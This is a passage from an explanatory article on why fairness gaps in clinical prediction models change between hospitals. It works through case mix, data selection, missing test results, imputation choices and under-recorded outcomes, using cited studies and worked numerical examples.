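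The outcome rate probably doesn't often change on its own. In Usher-Smith and colleagues' simulations, the underlying trait (blood sugar, say) varies continuously, and people above a cut-off have the disease. When the whole population's values move down, the disease becomes rarer, and more of the remaining cases lie near the cut-off. Sensitivity falls and specificity rises. Similarly, a district with more diabetes is likely to have more severe diabetes, so the severity problem applies there too. An outbreak that infects more people without making them any sicker would be closer to what the theorem assumes.

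### Prognosis and diagnosis

Some models predict an effect from its causes, such as a future heart attack from age and cholesterol. Others infer a cause from its effects, such as a present heart attack from chest pain and an electrocardiogram. Van Amsterdam (2024), in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, argues that these two kinds of model fail differently when the patients change. He defines a change in case mix as a change in how common the causes are, while the process that leads from cause to effect stays the same.

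| | Predicting an effect (most prognosis) | Inferring a cause (most diagnosis) |
|---|---|---|
| What differs between sites | The distribution of the predictors | How common the disease is |
| Calibration | Stays the same | Changes |
| Sensitivity, specificity and AUROC | Change | Stay the same |

The same reasoning applies within each group. If a model predicts heart disease within ten years, an evaluator should expect gaps in calibration to carry over better to new patients than gaps in sensitivity. If a model reads brain scans for stroke, the evaluator should expect gaps in sensitivity to carry over better.

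A model is guaranteed to stay calibrated as the mix of patients changes only if it predicts the correct risk at every combination of predictor values. Suppose a model predicts a 15% risk for mild patients whose true risk is 10%, and a 40% risk for severe patients whose true risk is 45%. With equal numbers of each, the predicted and observed averages are both 27.5%, so the model seems perfectly calibrated. In a group where 80% of patients are mild, the model predicts an average risk of 20%, but 17% have the outcome.

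Van Amsterdam tested the idea on a published review of heart disease models, using 1,170 external validations of 342 models. Changes in AUROC from the original study to the validation varied about eight times as much for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 15.1). This fits the theory, but only 16 of the validations were of diagnostic models, and the review had no figures on calibration. Another limitation is that diagnostic models often use causes of disease, such as age, alongside symptoms.

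In the third case, something else causes both the predictor and the outcome, and neither measure can be relied on to stay the same when the patients change. For example, yellow fingers predict lung cancer because smoking causes both. The invented emergency model is partly like this, because an infection raises the pulse and, separately, may kill the patient. Its evaluator therefore has little theoretical reason to expect any one measure to stay the same.

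Van Amsterdam also points out that if calibration and discrimination both stay the same at a new site, the most likely explanation is that the sites' patients hardly differ. Unchanged disparities may have the same explanation, so they are weak evidence about disparities at a third hospital whose patients do differ.

### Why the best possible model performs unequally

It is tempting to blame a gap on a poorly trained model. Pfohl and colleagues rule this out as a general explanation by studying the best possible predictor, which gives every patient the true probability of the outcome given the model's inputs. More data or better training could not improve it. Here is such a model at a threshold of 20%, with 1,000 patients in each group:

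| | Comparison group | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a true risk of 10% (not flagged) | 800 | 500 |
| Patients with a true risk of 50% (flagged) | 200 | 500 |
| Patients with the outcome | 80 + 100 = 180 | 50 + 250 = 300 |
| Sensitivity | 100 / 180 = 56% | 250 / 300 = 83% |
| False positive rate | 100 / 820 = 12% | 250 / 700 = 36% |

The model treats any two patients with the same risk alike, and every probability it predicts is correct. Sensitivity still differs by 28 percentage points between the groups, because a larger share of the comparison group's outcomes occur among people at low risk. Closing the gap would require a different threshold for each group, which means flagging some patients but not others at the same risk.

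Pfohl and colleagues work out what the best possible model guarantees under four kinds of difference. They compare groups within one population rather than sites, so the familiar names for these differences mean something slightly different here.

| Difference between groups | Example | Does a given score mean the same risk in each group? | Are sensitivity and false positive rate equal? |
|---|---|---|---|
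| Covariate shift: the predictors differ, but the same values carry the same risk | One group more often has a fast pulse | Yes | Not in general |
| Outcome shift: the predictors are alike, but the same values carry different risks | One group is frailer in ways nobody measures | Only if the model uses the group | Not in general |
| Label shift: the outcome is more common in one group, but looks the same | One group has more exposure to an infection | Only if the model uses the group | Only if the model does not use the group |
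| Presentation shift: the outcome is equally common, but looks different | Heart attacks cause chest pain in one group and breathlessness in another | Only if the model uses the group | Not in general |

None of the four guarantees equal average performance. Label shift comes closest, but it requires choosing between correct risk estimates and equal error rates. A model that takes a patient's group as an input gives higher risk estimates to everyone in the group with more disease. Those estimates are correct, but the model also flags more of the group's healthy members. Without that input, a model keeps its error rates equal but gets the risks wrong. The choice may not be available, because some predictors reveal the group. If a model can infer a patient's sex from an X-ray, leaving sex out of the inputs changes very little.

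### How selection into the data changes the result

Patients enter a dataset only after some event, such as a referral, an admission or a test. Pfohl and colleagues therefore treat the source data as a selected part of the full population where the model will be used. Whether a finding from the source data also holds in the full population depends on what determined which patients were included.

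If selection depends only on the predictors and the group, the best possible model that uses both stays calibrated for every group in the full population. For example, a model trained on data from a network that admits mainly patients with alarming vital signs can still estimate risks correctly, provided the network admits some patients of every kind. Gaps in sensitivity between groups still change, because the full population has a different mix of patients.

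Selection on the outcome does more damage. In one of their simulations, the dataset keeps 80% of patients with the outcome and 40% of those without it. This doubles the odds at every level of risk, so a model trained on the selected data predicts a 33% risk for a patient whose true risk is 20%. The error is the same in every group, so a given score still corresponds to the same true risk for everyone. In another simulation, the dataset keeps 80% of patients without the outcome in both groups, but 50% of those with it in the first group and 25% in the second. For patients with a true risk of 20%, the model then predicts about 14% in the first group and 7% in the second. A fairness check within the selected data would show good calibration for both groups.

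Something similar could happen in the invented network if ambulances took the sickest older patients to another hospital. Older patients in the network's data would then do better than those in the district as a whole, so the model would underestimate older patients' risk at the district hospital, which takes everyone.

### Is a gap a warning sign?

Researchers disagree about how to interpret gaps in a model's performance between groups. Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, define bias as any difference in performance for or against a group. They studied programs that read chest X-rays, where a sick patient wrongly labelled healthy may go untreated.

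Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) replied in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* that such a study cannot distinguish a biased algorithm from a biased dataset. Software had extracted the diagnoses from radiologists' written reports. When other researchers compared some of these labels with radiologists' own annotations, the label "no finding" scored 0.76 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Bernhardt and colleagues do not suggest that the models were fair. Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023) add in *No Fair Lunch* that when a disease looks different in different groups, it may not be equally predictable in all of them. They conclude that performance gaps alone are unlikely to be a meaningful measure of algorithmic bias.

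For a hospital deciding whether to use a model, the stricter definition is the safer one. Case mix explains why the model missed 42 patients in group B, but that explanation does not help those patients. The hospital needs to know about them, and it may need a lower threshold or an extra test for mild cases. However, the gap in sensitivity does not show whether the model is at fault. Retraining would not help if the model already made the best use of its inputs, and forcing the two sensitivities to match could make the predictions worse for everyone.

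Equal performance can also be misleading. In the table of true risks above, a model with a sensitivity of 56% in both groups would look fair to an evaluator who checks only for gaps, but it would be failing group B, where 83% is achievable without any extra alerts for low-risk patients. Pfohl and colleagues recommend adding comparisons that adjust for differences between the groups, but they warn that a badly fitted model can pass those comparisons too.

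The "best possible" model is also limited by the inputs somebody chose. If those inputs capture heart attacks with chest pain but miss those with breathlessness, even the best model will work less well for a group whose heart attacks more often cause breathlessness. The case for better inputs remains just as strong, because the hospital may be able to avoid a gap that a statistician can't avoid with the existing inputs.

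### Putting a limit on the change

If the conditions for a stable gap fail, it may still be possible to calculate how much the gap can change. *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (Chen, Raab and colleagues, 2022) derives upper limits on the disparity at a target that differs from the source by no more than a stated amount. A hospital that could tolerate a 10-point gap would then know, before using the model, whether the gap could exceed that.

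When only outcome rates change, the limit for two groups is

gap in share flagged at target ≤ gap at source + Σ *B* × |sensitivity − false positive rate|

where Σ means a sum over the groups and *B* is the most that a group's outcome rate can change. In the invented network, the model flags 15% of younger patients and 30% of older ones. If either group's deterioration rate could differ by up to 10 points at the district hospital, the gap there is at most 15 + 10 × 0.5 + 10 × 0.375 = 23.75 points. It gets that large only if the younger group's rate falls from 10% to zero while the older group's rises to 30%. If both rates rise by 10 points, which seems more likely in a poorer district, the gap shrinks to 13.75. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this weakness: the formula ignores the direction of change, so it overestimates the gap when both groups move the same way.

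For a change in the predictors, the limit adds a term for each group:

√[*β*(1 − *β*) × variance of the weights]

Here *β* is the share of the group that the model flags, and the weights are the ratios of target to source frequency, as in reweighting. Chen and colleagues state the limit for demographic parity, but the same algebra works for sensitivity if *β* and the weights describe only patients with the disease. In the severity example, group B's mild cases go from 50% to 80% and its severe cases from 50% to 20%. The weights are therefore 1.6 and 0.4, with a variance of 0.36, and *β* is 0.7. The limit is √(0.7 × 0.3 × 0.36), or 27.5 points, while the actual gap is 12 points.

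The limit is so loose because it allows for the worst change of that size, in which only patients the model misses become more common. In the example, mild cases become more common, and the model catches half of them.

Chen and colleagues have another approach to sensitivity that suits a hospital better because it relies on a question doctors can answer. The evaluator works out the lowest and highest plausible sensitivity for each group, then the largest possible gap between the groups. If doctors are confident that between 20% and 80% of each group's cases are mild, sensitivity lies between 58% and 82% in both groups, and the gap cannot exceed 24 points, which is still a wide margin.

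The team tested these limits on census data covering 1.6 million people, with models that predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. For models moved from 2014 to 2018 within a state, the limit on the demographic parity gap was higher than the actual gap but of the same order of magnitude. For models moved between states, the limit was useful only at some thresholds. Limits for hospitals are unlikely to be tighter, because hospitals differ in more ways than states do in census data.

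Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *From Fragile to Certified*, take a more general approach and search for the largest disparity among all datasets within a chosen distance of the observed one. Distance measures how far the patients' predictor values would have to move. The method holds each group's size and outcome rate fixed. This matters little for equalized odds, because changing outcome rates alone does not affect it. But a certificate for demographic parity would not cover a hospital where one group is ill more often than in the observed data. The evaluator also has to choose the distance, and it is hard to see how anyone would know the right one for two hospitals before collecting data from both.

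All these limits depend on a correct assumption about the kind of change. The district hospital's patients probably differ from the network's both in their vital signs on arrival and in how often patients with the same vital signs deteriorate. Chen and colleagues warn that adding their separate limits does not give a valid limit for a combined change like this.

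## Why can disparities change when predictors go unrecorded?

A model's disparities could differ between two hospitals even if both saw the same patients, with the same illnesses, and differed only in how often staff ordered a certain blood test. This is because the model can use only the test results in its input data.

Take a model that flags every patient with an abnormal result. Of the patients who will deteriorate (the cases), 70% would have an abnormal result if someone tested them. The model flags 30% of all other cases, meaning those with a normal result and those nobody tested. If staff test a share *t* of a group's cases, regardless of what the result would be, then

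sensitivity = 0.7*t* + 0.3 × (1 − 0.7*t*) = 0.3 + 0.49*t*

| | Tested, group A | Tested, group B | Sensitivity, group A | Sensitivity, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 95% | 90% | 76.6% | 74.1% |
| Target | 70% | 40% | 64.3% | 49.6% |

The gap in sensitivity is 0.49 times the gap in testing rates, so it grows from 2.5 points to 14.7. It would stay at 2.5 points if testing fell by the same number of percentage points in both groups. For example, testing rates of 45% and 40% would give sensitivities of 52.1% and 49.6%, both much lower than at the source.

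False alarms, unlike missed cases, become less common when tests go unordered, because the model has no abnormal result to flag. Suppose 10% of the patients who will stay stable have an abnormal result, and the model flags those whose result is recorded plus 5% of the other stable patients. The false positive rate falls from 14.0% in the source to 11.7% in the target for group A, and from 13.6% to 8.8% for group B. In the target, group B has fewer false alarms than group A but more missed cases.

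Sensitivity also depends on which patients the staff choose to test. If they test 40% of group B's cases and all the results are abnormal, sensitivity is 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.30 = 58%. If they test the same share but start with everyone whose result would be normal, sensitivity is 37%, the lowest possible value. An evaluator who knows only that 60% of the results are missing cannot tell where the model's sensitivity lies between these two values.

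### How groups come to have different gaps

The chance that staff record a value may be the same for every patient (missing completely at random), depend only on recorded facts (missing at random), or depend on unrecorded facts, such as the value itself (missing not at random).

Jeanselme, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2023), in *Imputation Strategies Under Clinical Presence*, connect these mechanisms to three ways in which medicine can treat groups differently.

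| Situation | What determines whether staff record the value | Example | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited access to care | The patient's group | One group lives far from a hospital and has fewer check-ups | Missing at random, if the record shows the group |
| Misinformed collection | Another recorded value | Chest pain leads to a heart scan, but women with heart failure more often have fatigue | Missing at random |
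| Confirmation bias | The value itself, or a doctor's unrecorded impression of it | Family doctors weigh patients who look underweight or overweight | Missing not at random |

Only the first situation involves the group directly. But a rule that doesn't depend on group membership can still leave one group with more gaps in its records if the disease is more common or looks different in that group. For example, a guideline written for chest pain leaves women with more gaps even when doctors apply it identically to everyone.

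### Filling the gaps

Most models need a number for every input, so developers fill in missing values, a step called imputation. They often use a normal value, assuming doctors would have tested anyone they were worried about. *Potential source of bias in AI models*, a paper on lactate tests for intensive care patients with sepsis, warns that this practice probably introduces bias. The model in the blood test example also treats untested patients as if their results were normal, so the group with less testing looks healthier than it is.

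Another choice is the average of the recorded values, either for all patients or for the patient's own group. Using the group's own average seems fairer, and researchers often do it for that reason. Jeanselme and colleagues prove that it can make the data worse for the group it is supposed to help. When a developer fills every gap in a group with one number,

average squared error = (number filled in − mean of the missing values)² + variance of the missing values

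The second term does not depend on the number chosen, so the best number is the one closest to the mean of the missing values, which is unknown.

Suppose the recorded respiratory rates at the district hospital average 26 breaths a minute for older patients and 20 for all patients. If rates are missing because of staff shortages, the older patients without a recorded rate probably average 26 too. The older patients' average is then the right value to fill in, and the overall average is 6 too low. But if nurses count breaths only for patients who look breathless, the older patients without a recorded rate may average 18. The older patients' average is then 8 too high, which could cause false alarms, and the overall average is only 2 too high. The recorded data are the same in both cases, so no analysis of those data can show which average to use.

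A more elaborate method, multiple imputation by chained equations, estimates each missing value from the patient's other values. It repeats this several times with some random variation, and the developer averages the resulting predictions. The standard version assumes that values are missing at random. Statisticians often advise adding more information about the patient, including their group, to make that assumption more plausible.

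Developers can also give the model a missingness indicator, an extra input that records whether a value is missing. This often improves predictions where the gaps reflect doctors' judgement, but it can make them worse at a target site where the gaps have other causes. Suppose that in the network, 30% of patients with a lactate result deteriorate and 10% of those without one do, because doctors order the test when they are worried. At the district hospital, testing depends on whether the laboratory is open, and 20% of patients deteriorate whether or not they are tested. If staff there test 70% of younger patients and 40% of older ones, a model that used only the indicator would predict an average risk of 24% for younger patients and 18% for older ones, although the true risk is 20% for both.

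Finally, developers and evaluators can drop every patient with a missing value, which is called complete-case analysis. Like other filters, this can hide a disparity. In the blood test example, the measured sensitivity at the target would be 79% for both groups. If a developer dropped these patients before training, the model would be fitted only to patients with full records and might not suit patients with gaps. Jeanselme and colleagues cite earlier research in which replacing missing values with averages gave fairer results than dropping patients.

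### The same method under different mechanisms

To find out how much the choice of method matters, Jeanselme and colleagues simulated 101,000 patients, 1,000 of whom belonged to a minority. Two-thirds of each group had a disease, which raised one measurement in the majority and a second measurement in the minority. The team then deleted half of the second measurements among patients who met a certain condition. For limited access, the condition was belonging to the minority. For misinformed collection, it was a high first measurement, and for confirmation bias, it was a high second measurement. After filling the gaps, they trained a logistic regression, a standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes. These are the minority's average AUROCs over 100 repetitions:

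| | Overall average | Group average | Chained equations | Chained equations using group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited access | 0.679 | 0.872 | 0.651 | 0.795 |
| Misinformed collection | 0.785 | 0.753 | 0.815 | 0.804 |
| Confirmation bias | 0.641 | 0.650 | 0.652 | 0.630 |

Using group membership helped the minority a great deal under limited access and harmed it slightly under misinformed collection. A developer who looked only at overall performance would have missed almost all of this, because the minority was 1% of the patients. Under limited access, the overall AUROC was 0.995 or 0.996 whichever method the team used.

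Missingness indicators had equally inconsistent effects. Adding them to the chained equations that used the group lowered the minority's AUROC from 0.795 to 0.694 under limited access but raised it from 0.630 to 0.774 under confirmation bias.

The size of these effects depends heavily on the study's design. The disease looked completely different in the two groups, and the model learned almost entirely from the majority. The confirmation bias rule is also odd because it deletes high values, while the doctors in the paper's examples tend to record abnormal values and skip normal ones.

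### An experiment with intensive care records

The same team then used real records from MIMIC-III, a public intensive care dataset, to predict which of 36,296 adults who had survived their first day in intensive care would die in the following week. The predictions used the latest results of 67 laboratory tests. Doctors placed an average of 5.2 test orders for Black patients on the first day, compared with 5.9 for other patients. Both groups had about the same number of different tests (41 of the 67), so Black patients' latest results were probably somewhat older. Patients who died had more orders than survivors but fewer different tests.

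The team assumed that a hospital could give priority care to the 30% of patients with the highest predicted risk, and counted the high-risk patients it would miss. In the table, "group" means ethnicity in the first two rows and insurance in the last two.

| False negative rate | Overall average | Group average | Chained equations | Chained equations using group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black patients | 27.1% | 45.8% | 31.4% | 33.6% |
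| Other patients | 36.6% | 35.0% | 37.1% | 37.1% |
| Privately insured | 43.7% | 59.6% | 42.3% | 51.0% |
| Other insurance | 33.6% | 31.0% | 34.8% | 34.4% |

The model misses a smaller share of the deaths among Black patients than among other patients when the overall average is used, but a larger share when the group average is used. AUROC is nearly the same for both methods, overall (0.745 and 0.744) and among Black patients (0.807 and 0.802). The model therefore ranks Black patients against each other about as well with the group average, but Black patients as a whole have probably moved down the list, below the cut-off for priority care.

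The result for Black patients is much less certain than the table suggests. The spread of the published estimates implies that only about 36 Black patients in the test set died, so the 19-point difference between the first two methods amounts to about seven people. Jeanselme, De-Arteaga and colleagues attributed the harm to a different method in an earlier version of the experiment, published in 2022 under the same title. There, adding ethnicity to the chained equations halved the share of Black patients who got priority and doubled the false negative gap in favour of other patients. In the later version, the same step raised Black patients' false negative rate by only 2 points and left it below the rate for others.

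The insurance result is more reliable because it is based on about 145 deaths among privately insured patients. Here the group average harmed the privately insured, who are usually the better-off group.

Missingness indicators made the model more accurate but widened the gap between the sexes. When the team added them to the chained equations that used sex, AUROC rose from 0.726 to 0.772 for women and from 0.738 to 0.796 for men, so the gap doubled from 1.2 points to 2.4. That alone would be a strange reason to reject the indicators, since predictions improved for both sexes. The indicators may do more harm in other settings. *Missingness and Equity of Clinical Model Predictive Performance*, a doctoral dissertation, compared ways of handling missing data in a model for allocating palliative care at one site. None of them removed the racial disparities, and the indicators produced the largest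 ones, which would have directed more care to white patients.

Jeanselme and colleagues recommend trying several methods of handling missing data and reporting whether the fairness result changes. They cite a review of machine-learning papers on clinical problems, in which only 24% of papers examined how their handling of missing data affected their conclusions, and fewer than 10% reported their assumptions about it. The district hospital would have to repeat the comparison on its own records, because the method that worked best in the network may suit only the network's reasons for missing data.

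### Same patients, fuller records

Poorer patients often have less complete records, and models may work less well for them. At a children's practice in Minnesota, asthma severity was missing from the records of 41% of the asthma patients whose homes ranked in the lowest quarter by size and value, compared with 24% of the others. A model that predicted asthma attacks over the next year had a balanced error rate (the average of its false positive and false negative rates) 1.35 times as high for the poorer children, but the test set included only 15 of them. Attacks were also more common among the poorer children (53% compared with 32%), so differences between the patients, as well as between their records, may have contributed to the gap in performance.

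A researcher can separate the two by changing the records while keeping the same patients. Teeple, Smith and colleagues did this in *Exploring the impact of missingness on racial disparities in predictive performance*, using a version of TriageGO, software that Johns Hopkins Hospital uses to help sort emergency patients by urgency. One of its inputs is the problem list, where clinicians record a patient's medical conditions. If nobody has entered a condition, the model receives the same zero as it would for a patient without it. The team used data from 61,782 emergency visits by Black and white patients and tested the model twice on the same patients, first with the problem list as it stood at triage, then with the list as it stood at the end of the visit, including any hospital stay that followed.

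The fuller lists raised AUROC by between 0.027 and 0.058, depending on the group and the outcome. The gain for predicting hospital admission was 0.057 for Black patients and 0.058 for white patients. None of the gains in AUROC differed by race, but some other measures changed slightly more for white patients.

This is roughly what we would expect from the blood test example, because the problem list was empty at triage for 36% of patients in each group. By the end of the visit, it was still empty for 24% of Black patients and 20% of white patients, so the "complete" records that the team used for comparison were less complete for Black patients. A hospital where problem lists were empty much more often for one group at triage could get a different result.

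The missing entries probably did less harm than the gains suggest. Some conditions on the final list, such as sepsis, may have begun after triage, so the team repeated the analysis without updating sepsis and acute kidney injury. Staff also have more time to add conditions to a patient's list if they admit the patient, so a long list partly reveals that the patient was admitted. The largest gains were in predicting admission.

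### Training on continuous records

A developer might try to avoid these problems by training only on patients whose records are nearly complete. Huang and colleagues tested how well this works for a model that predicts a diagnosis of type 2 diabetes. They divided their Florida patients into high and low continuity by comparing their records with insurance claims. Under the main definition of diabetes, 24,043 patients had the disease, and the team matched each to a patient without it by age, sex and continuity. Their model was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. Its inputs included ethnicity, blood pressure, body mass index, smoking and earlier diagnoses. Basic items were often missing, including body mass index for 78% of the patients with diabetes. The paper is an unfinished preprint, with "xx" where the study dates should be, so its figures may change.

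| AUROC | Tested on high continuity | Tested on low continuity | Tested on everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on high continuity | 0.901 | 0.569 | 0.651 |
| Trained on low continuity | 0.600 | 0.795 | 0.748 |
| Trained on everyone | 0.860 | 0.788 | 0.806 |

The model trained on continuous records was excellent for patients with such records, but little better than chance for low-continuity patients. The model trained on low-continuity patients had an AUROC of 0.795 for those patients and 0.600 for patients with continuous records. It should have done at least as well on the second group if low-continuity patients were simply harder to predict, so the two models had evidently learned different patterns. One likely reason is that an absent diagnosis means different things in the two kinds of record. If a full record doesn't mention high blood pressure, the patient probably doesn't have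 it, but a sparse record may omit it because another clinic made the diagnosis.

Patients with high continuity were also much more likely to be on Medicaid, and so to be poor. But the same large drop occurred among Medicaid patients alone (from 0.906 to 0.587) and among Medicare patients alone (from 0.932 to 0.550), so insurance type does not explain it.

Compared with the model trained only on high-continuity patients, the model trained on all patients had an AUROC 4 points lower for high-continuity patients and 22 points higher for low-continuity patients. That is a good tradeoff for a hospital that has both kinds of patient. Training on all patients worked less well in Medicare, where only 11% of the patients with diabetes had high continuity. For those high-continuity patients, the model trained on all Medicare patients had an AUROC of 0.688, compared with 0.932 for the model trained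 on high-continuity patients alone.

The disparities between ethnic groups changed even more than the AUROCs. These are the false positive rates under the main definition of diabetes:

| Trained on | Tested on | White | Black | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High continuity | High continuity | 3.1% | 7.7% | 17.3% |
| High continuity | Low continuity | 25.0% | 49.4% | 69.5% |
| Low continuity | Low continuity | 7.5% | 21.2% | 12.4% |
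| Low continuity | High continuity | 28.7% | 63.8% | 65.2% |
| Everyone | Everyone | 7.3% | 18.6% | 17.2% |

When the team moved the first model from high-continuity to low-continuity patients, the gap between Hispanic and white patients grew from 14.2 points to 44.5, and the gap between Black and white patients grew from 4.6 to 24.4. A fairness check on only the high-continuity patients would not have revealed disparities this large. It is harder to tell how they would affect care, because the paper calls the false negative rate its main fairness measure but reports only false positives by group.

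Black and Hispanic patients in this sample had more continuous records than white patients, who made up 64% of the low-continuity group, so thin records do not seem to explain why Black and Hispanic patients did badly. These figures contradict the paper's discussion, which describes patients with incomplete records as mostly from minorities.

Using ethnicity as an input may explain more. The team had not matched patients with and without diabetes on ethnicity, so the model could use it to tell them apart. Removing ethnicity lowered AUROC from 0.838 to 0.698 in one group of patients. Higher risk estimates for a whole ethnic group cause more false alarms in that group, and the effect gets worse if the model relies on a pattern that holds only among patients with continuous records.

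The direction of the disparity also depended on how the team defined diabetes. Under the main definition, which relies on diagnosis codes, false positive rates were mostly higher for Black and Hispanic patients, though the paper describes them as consistently higher. A second definition required a diagnosis code plus a high result on HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over recent months. Under that definition, with both types of insurance combined, white patients had a higher false positive rate than both Black and Hispanic patients in eight of the nine combinations of training and test data.

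## What if the outcomes themselves are under-recorded?

As in the earlier example of patients who died at home, unrecorded outcomes can change a measured disparity without changing what the model does for patients. How much the disparity changes depends on the measure and on which cases go unrecorded. But if outcomes were also missing from the training data, the model learned from incomplete records, and this harms patients.

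### How each measure goes wrong

Suppose that staff record a share *s* of a group's true cases and never record a false one. Suppose also that they are as likely to record a case the model missed as one it flagged. An unrecorded case then counts as a patient without the outcome. With *p* as the group's true outcome rate,

measured sensitivity = sensitivity

measured PPV = *s* × PPV

measured false positive rate = [(1 − *p*) × false positive rate + *p* × (1 − *s*) × sensitivity] / (1 − *ps*)

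Sensitivity stays the same because the recorded cases are a random sample of all cases. PPV falls because the model raises just as many alerts, but fewer count as correct. Alerts for unrecorded cases are counted as false alarms, which raises the false positive rate.

In an example group of 1,000 patients, 20% have the outcome. The model has a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 10%.

| | All cases recorded | *s* = 0.9 | *s* = 0.5 |
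|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded cases | 200 | 180 | 100 |
| Recorded cases that the model flagged | 160 | 144 | 80 |
| Apparent false alarms | 80 | 96 | 160 |
| Measured sensitivity | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Measured PPV | 67% | 60% | 33% |
| Measured false positive rate | 10% | 11.7% | 17.8% |

If the last two columns described two groups at the district hospital, the evaluator would report a 27-point gap in PPV for a model that works identically in both. Uneven recording can also hide a real gap. If the true PPVs are 80% and 40%, and staff record half of the first group's cases and all of the second's, both measured PPVs will be 40%.

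Under-recording also distorts measured calibration, because it multiplies the ratio of observed to expected outcomes by *s*. A well-calibrated model will seem to overestimate risk in the group with more unrecorded cases. If the hospital then recalibrates the model to match its records, the model will underestimate that group's true risk, creating a real disparity.

AUROC is less fragile. Jain, White and Radivojac (2017), in *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, studied data in which some cases are confirmed and everyone else is unknown. If *h* is the share of hidden cases among patients with no recorded outcome, their result gives

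measured AUROC = (1 − *h*) × AUROC + *h* / 2

In the example, when *s* is 0.9, *h* is 2.4% and a true AUROC of 0.90 would be measured as 0.89. When *s* is 0.5, *h* is 11% and the same AUROC would be measured as 0.86.

Falsely recorded outcomes would also affect measured sensitivity. If a model flags 80% of patients who have the outcome and 10% of those who don't, and 10% of the recorded cases never had the outcome, perhaps because of a billing code, measured sensitivity would be 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 10% = 73%.

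### When flagged patients get more tests

Sensitivity is a safe measure to compare only if the recording of outcomes is unrelated to the model's predictions, and often the two are related. An alert may prompt a doctor to order the test that confirms the disease. Even when nobody sees the alerts, the model uses many of the same signs that lead doctors to order tests. Benitez-Aurioles, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting heterogeneous diagnostic bias when developing clinical prediction models*, analysed 123,460 participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study. They estimated that having diabetes multiplied the odds of a urine test for kidney disease in a given six months by about 10. Diabetes is also a major risk factor for kidney disease, so a kidney model will tend to flag the same people that doctors test.

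Let staff record a share *s*₁ of the cases that the model flagged and *s*₀ of those it missed. Then

measured odds = true odds × *s*₁ / *s*₀

where the odds are sensitivity / (1 − sensitivity). Suppose the model flags 80% of group A's cases and 60% of group B's. Staff record 90% of group A's cases, flagged or not, so its measured sensitivity is correct. In group B they record 90% of the flagged cases but 30% of the others. Out of every 100 cases in group B, the record contains 54 that the model flagged and 12 that it missed, which gives a sensitivity of 82%. A 20-point gap against group B has become a 2-point gap in its favour.

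Severity can have the same effect without any alerts. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues estimated that doctors tested 2.5% of people with early kidney disease or none in each six-month period, compared with 58% of those with late disease. The recorded cases are therefore mostly advanced ones, which are usually easier to predict. The earlier model catches 50% of mild cases and 90% of severe ones, so its true sensitivity is 70% in a group with equal numbers of each. If staff record 20% of the mild cases and 90% of the severe ones, its measured sensitivity is 83%.

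### Unequal testing

Many developers label untested patients as not having the disease. In *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022) explain that this is common in models for sepsis, because its definition relies on laboratory results. They call any difference in testing rates between groups *disparate censorship*, and a difference between patients at equal risk *undertesting*. A healthier group may therefore have fewer tests without being undertested.

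Researchers worked out when a model trained on under-recorded outcomes would rank patients less well in one group than in another. They checked the results on simulated patients whose true outcomes they knew.

- If the groups have the same mix of predictors and the same risks, undertesting opens no gap, because the model cannot tell the groups apart.
- If one group has more high-risk patients, undertesting that group opens a gap, which grows as the undertesting gets worse. Undertesting the lower-risk group did little harm in the simulation, where the AUROC gap was never more than 0.01.
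- If the disease looks different in the two groups, a gap can open when doctors' reasons for testing don't match one group's signs of disease.

The simulated disease was perfectly predictable from the inputs, which no real disease is. The second result is also less reassuring for a hospital that uses a fixed threshold, because a model can rank an undertested group's patients correctly and still underestimate all their risks.

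To see how unequal testing is in practice, Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues (2024), in *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias*, compared Black and white patients' emergency visits at two teaching hospitals, in Boston and Michigan. In Boston, 69.6% of white patients' visits and 60.5% of Black patients' visits included a complete blood count. The team then matched each Black patient's visit with a white patient's visit of the same age, sex, main complaint and triage score, dropping visits that had no match. Most of the difference disappeared:

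| Test (Boston, matched visits) | White patients | Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| Complete blood count | 63.0% | 61.3% |
| Metabolic panel | 63.2% | 61.7% |
| Blood culture | 10.3% | 9.5% |
| Troponin (for heart damage) | 17.2% | 19.3% |

The Michigan results were similar, including the reversal for troponin. Nurses may assign triage scores differently by race, but leaving the score out of the matching made little difference.

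These gaps are small, and their effect on a fairness check is unclear. Black patients had blood cultures 0.92 times as often as white patients. If that meant doctors detected only 92% of serious infections in Black patients, a true PPV of 60% would be measured as 55%. But *s* covers only patients who have the infection, while the testing rate covers everyone. The extra cultures for white patients may all have been negative, in which case *s* would be the same for both groups.

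The researchers could not tell whether the differences came from too little testing of one group or too much of the other. Ellenbogen, Weygandt and colleagues (2024) lean towards the second explanation in *Race and Ethnicity and Diagnostic Testing for Common Conditions*, suggesting that white patients may be getting more unnecessary tests. They studied 3.7 million US emergency encounters that ended in a diagnosis such as chest pain or fainting, and found that Black patients had lower odds of a related test.

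An evaluator also cannot assume that the disadvantaged group always has the least complete outcomes. In the UK kidney data, women had 0.69 times the odds of a test that men had, but non-white participants had 1.49 times the odds that white participants had, and people in the most deprived areas had slightly higher odds than others. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues suspect that illnesses missing from their analysis explain the last two findings.

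### Cost as a proxy for need

A record can contain an outcome for every patient and still understate one group's illness. The best-known case is a US model that used health-care costs to represent health needs. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues obtained its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one academic hospital for *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019). Patients in the top 3% of scores automatically qualified for a programme that offered dedicated nurses and extra appointments.

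The model was fair when judged by cost. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, care over the following year cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But at the programme's cut-off score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than care for white patients with the same number of conditions.

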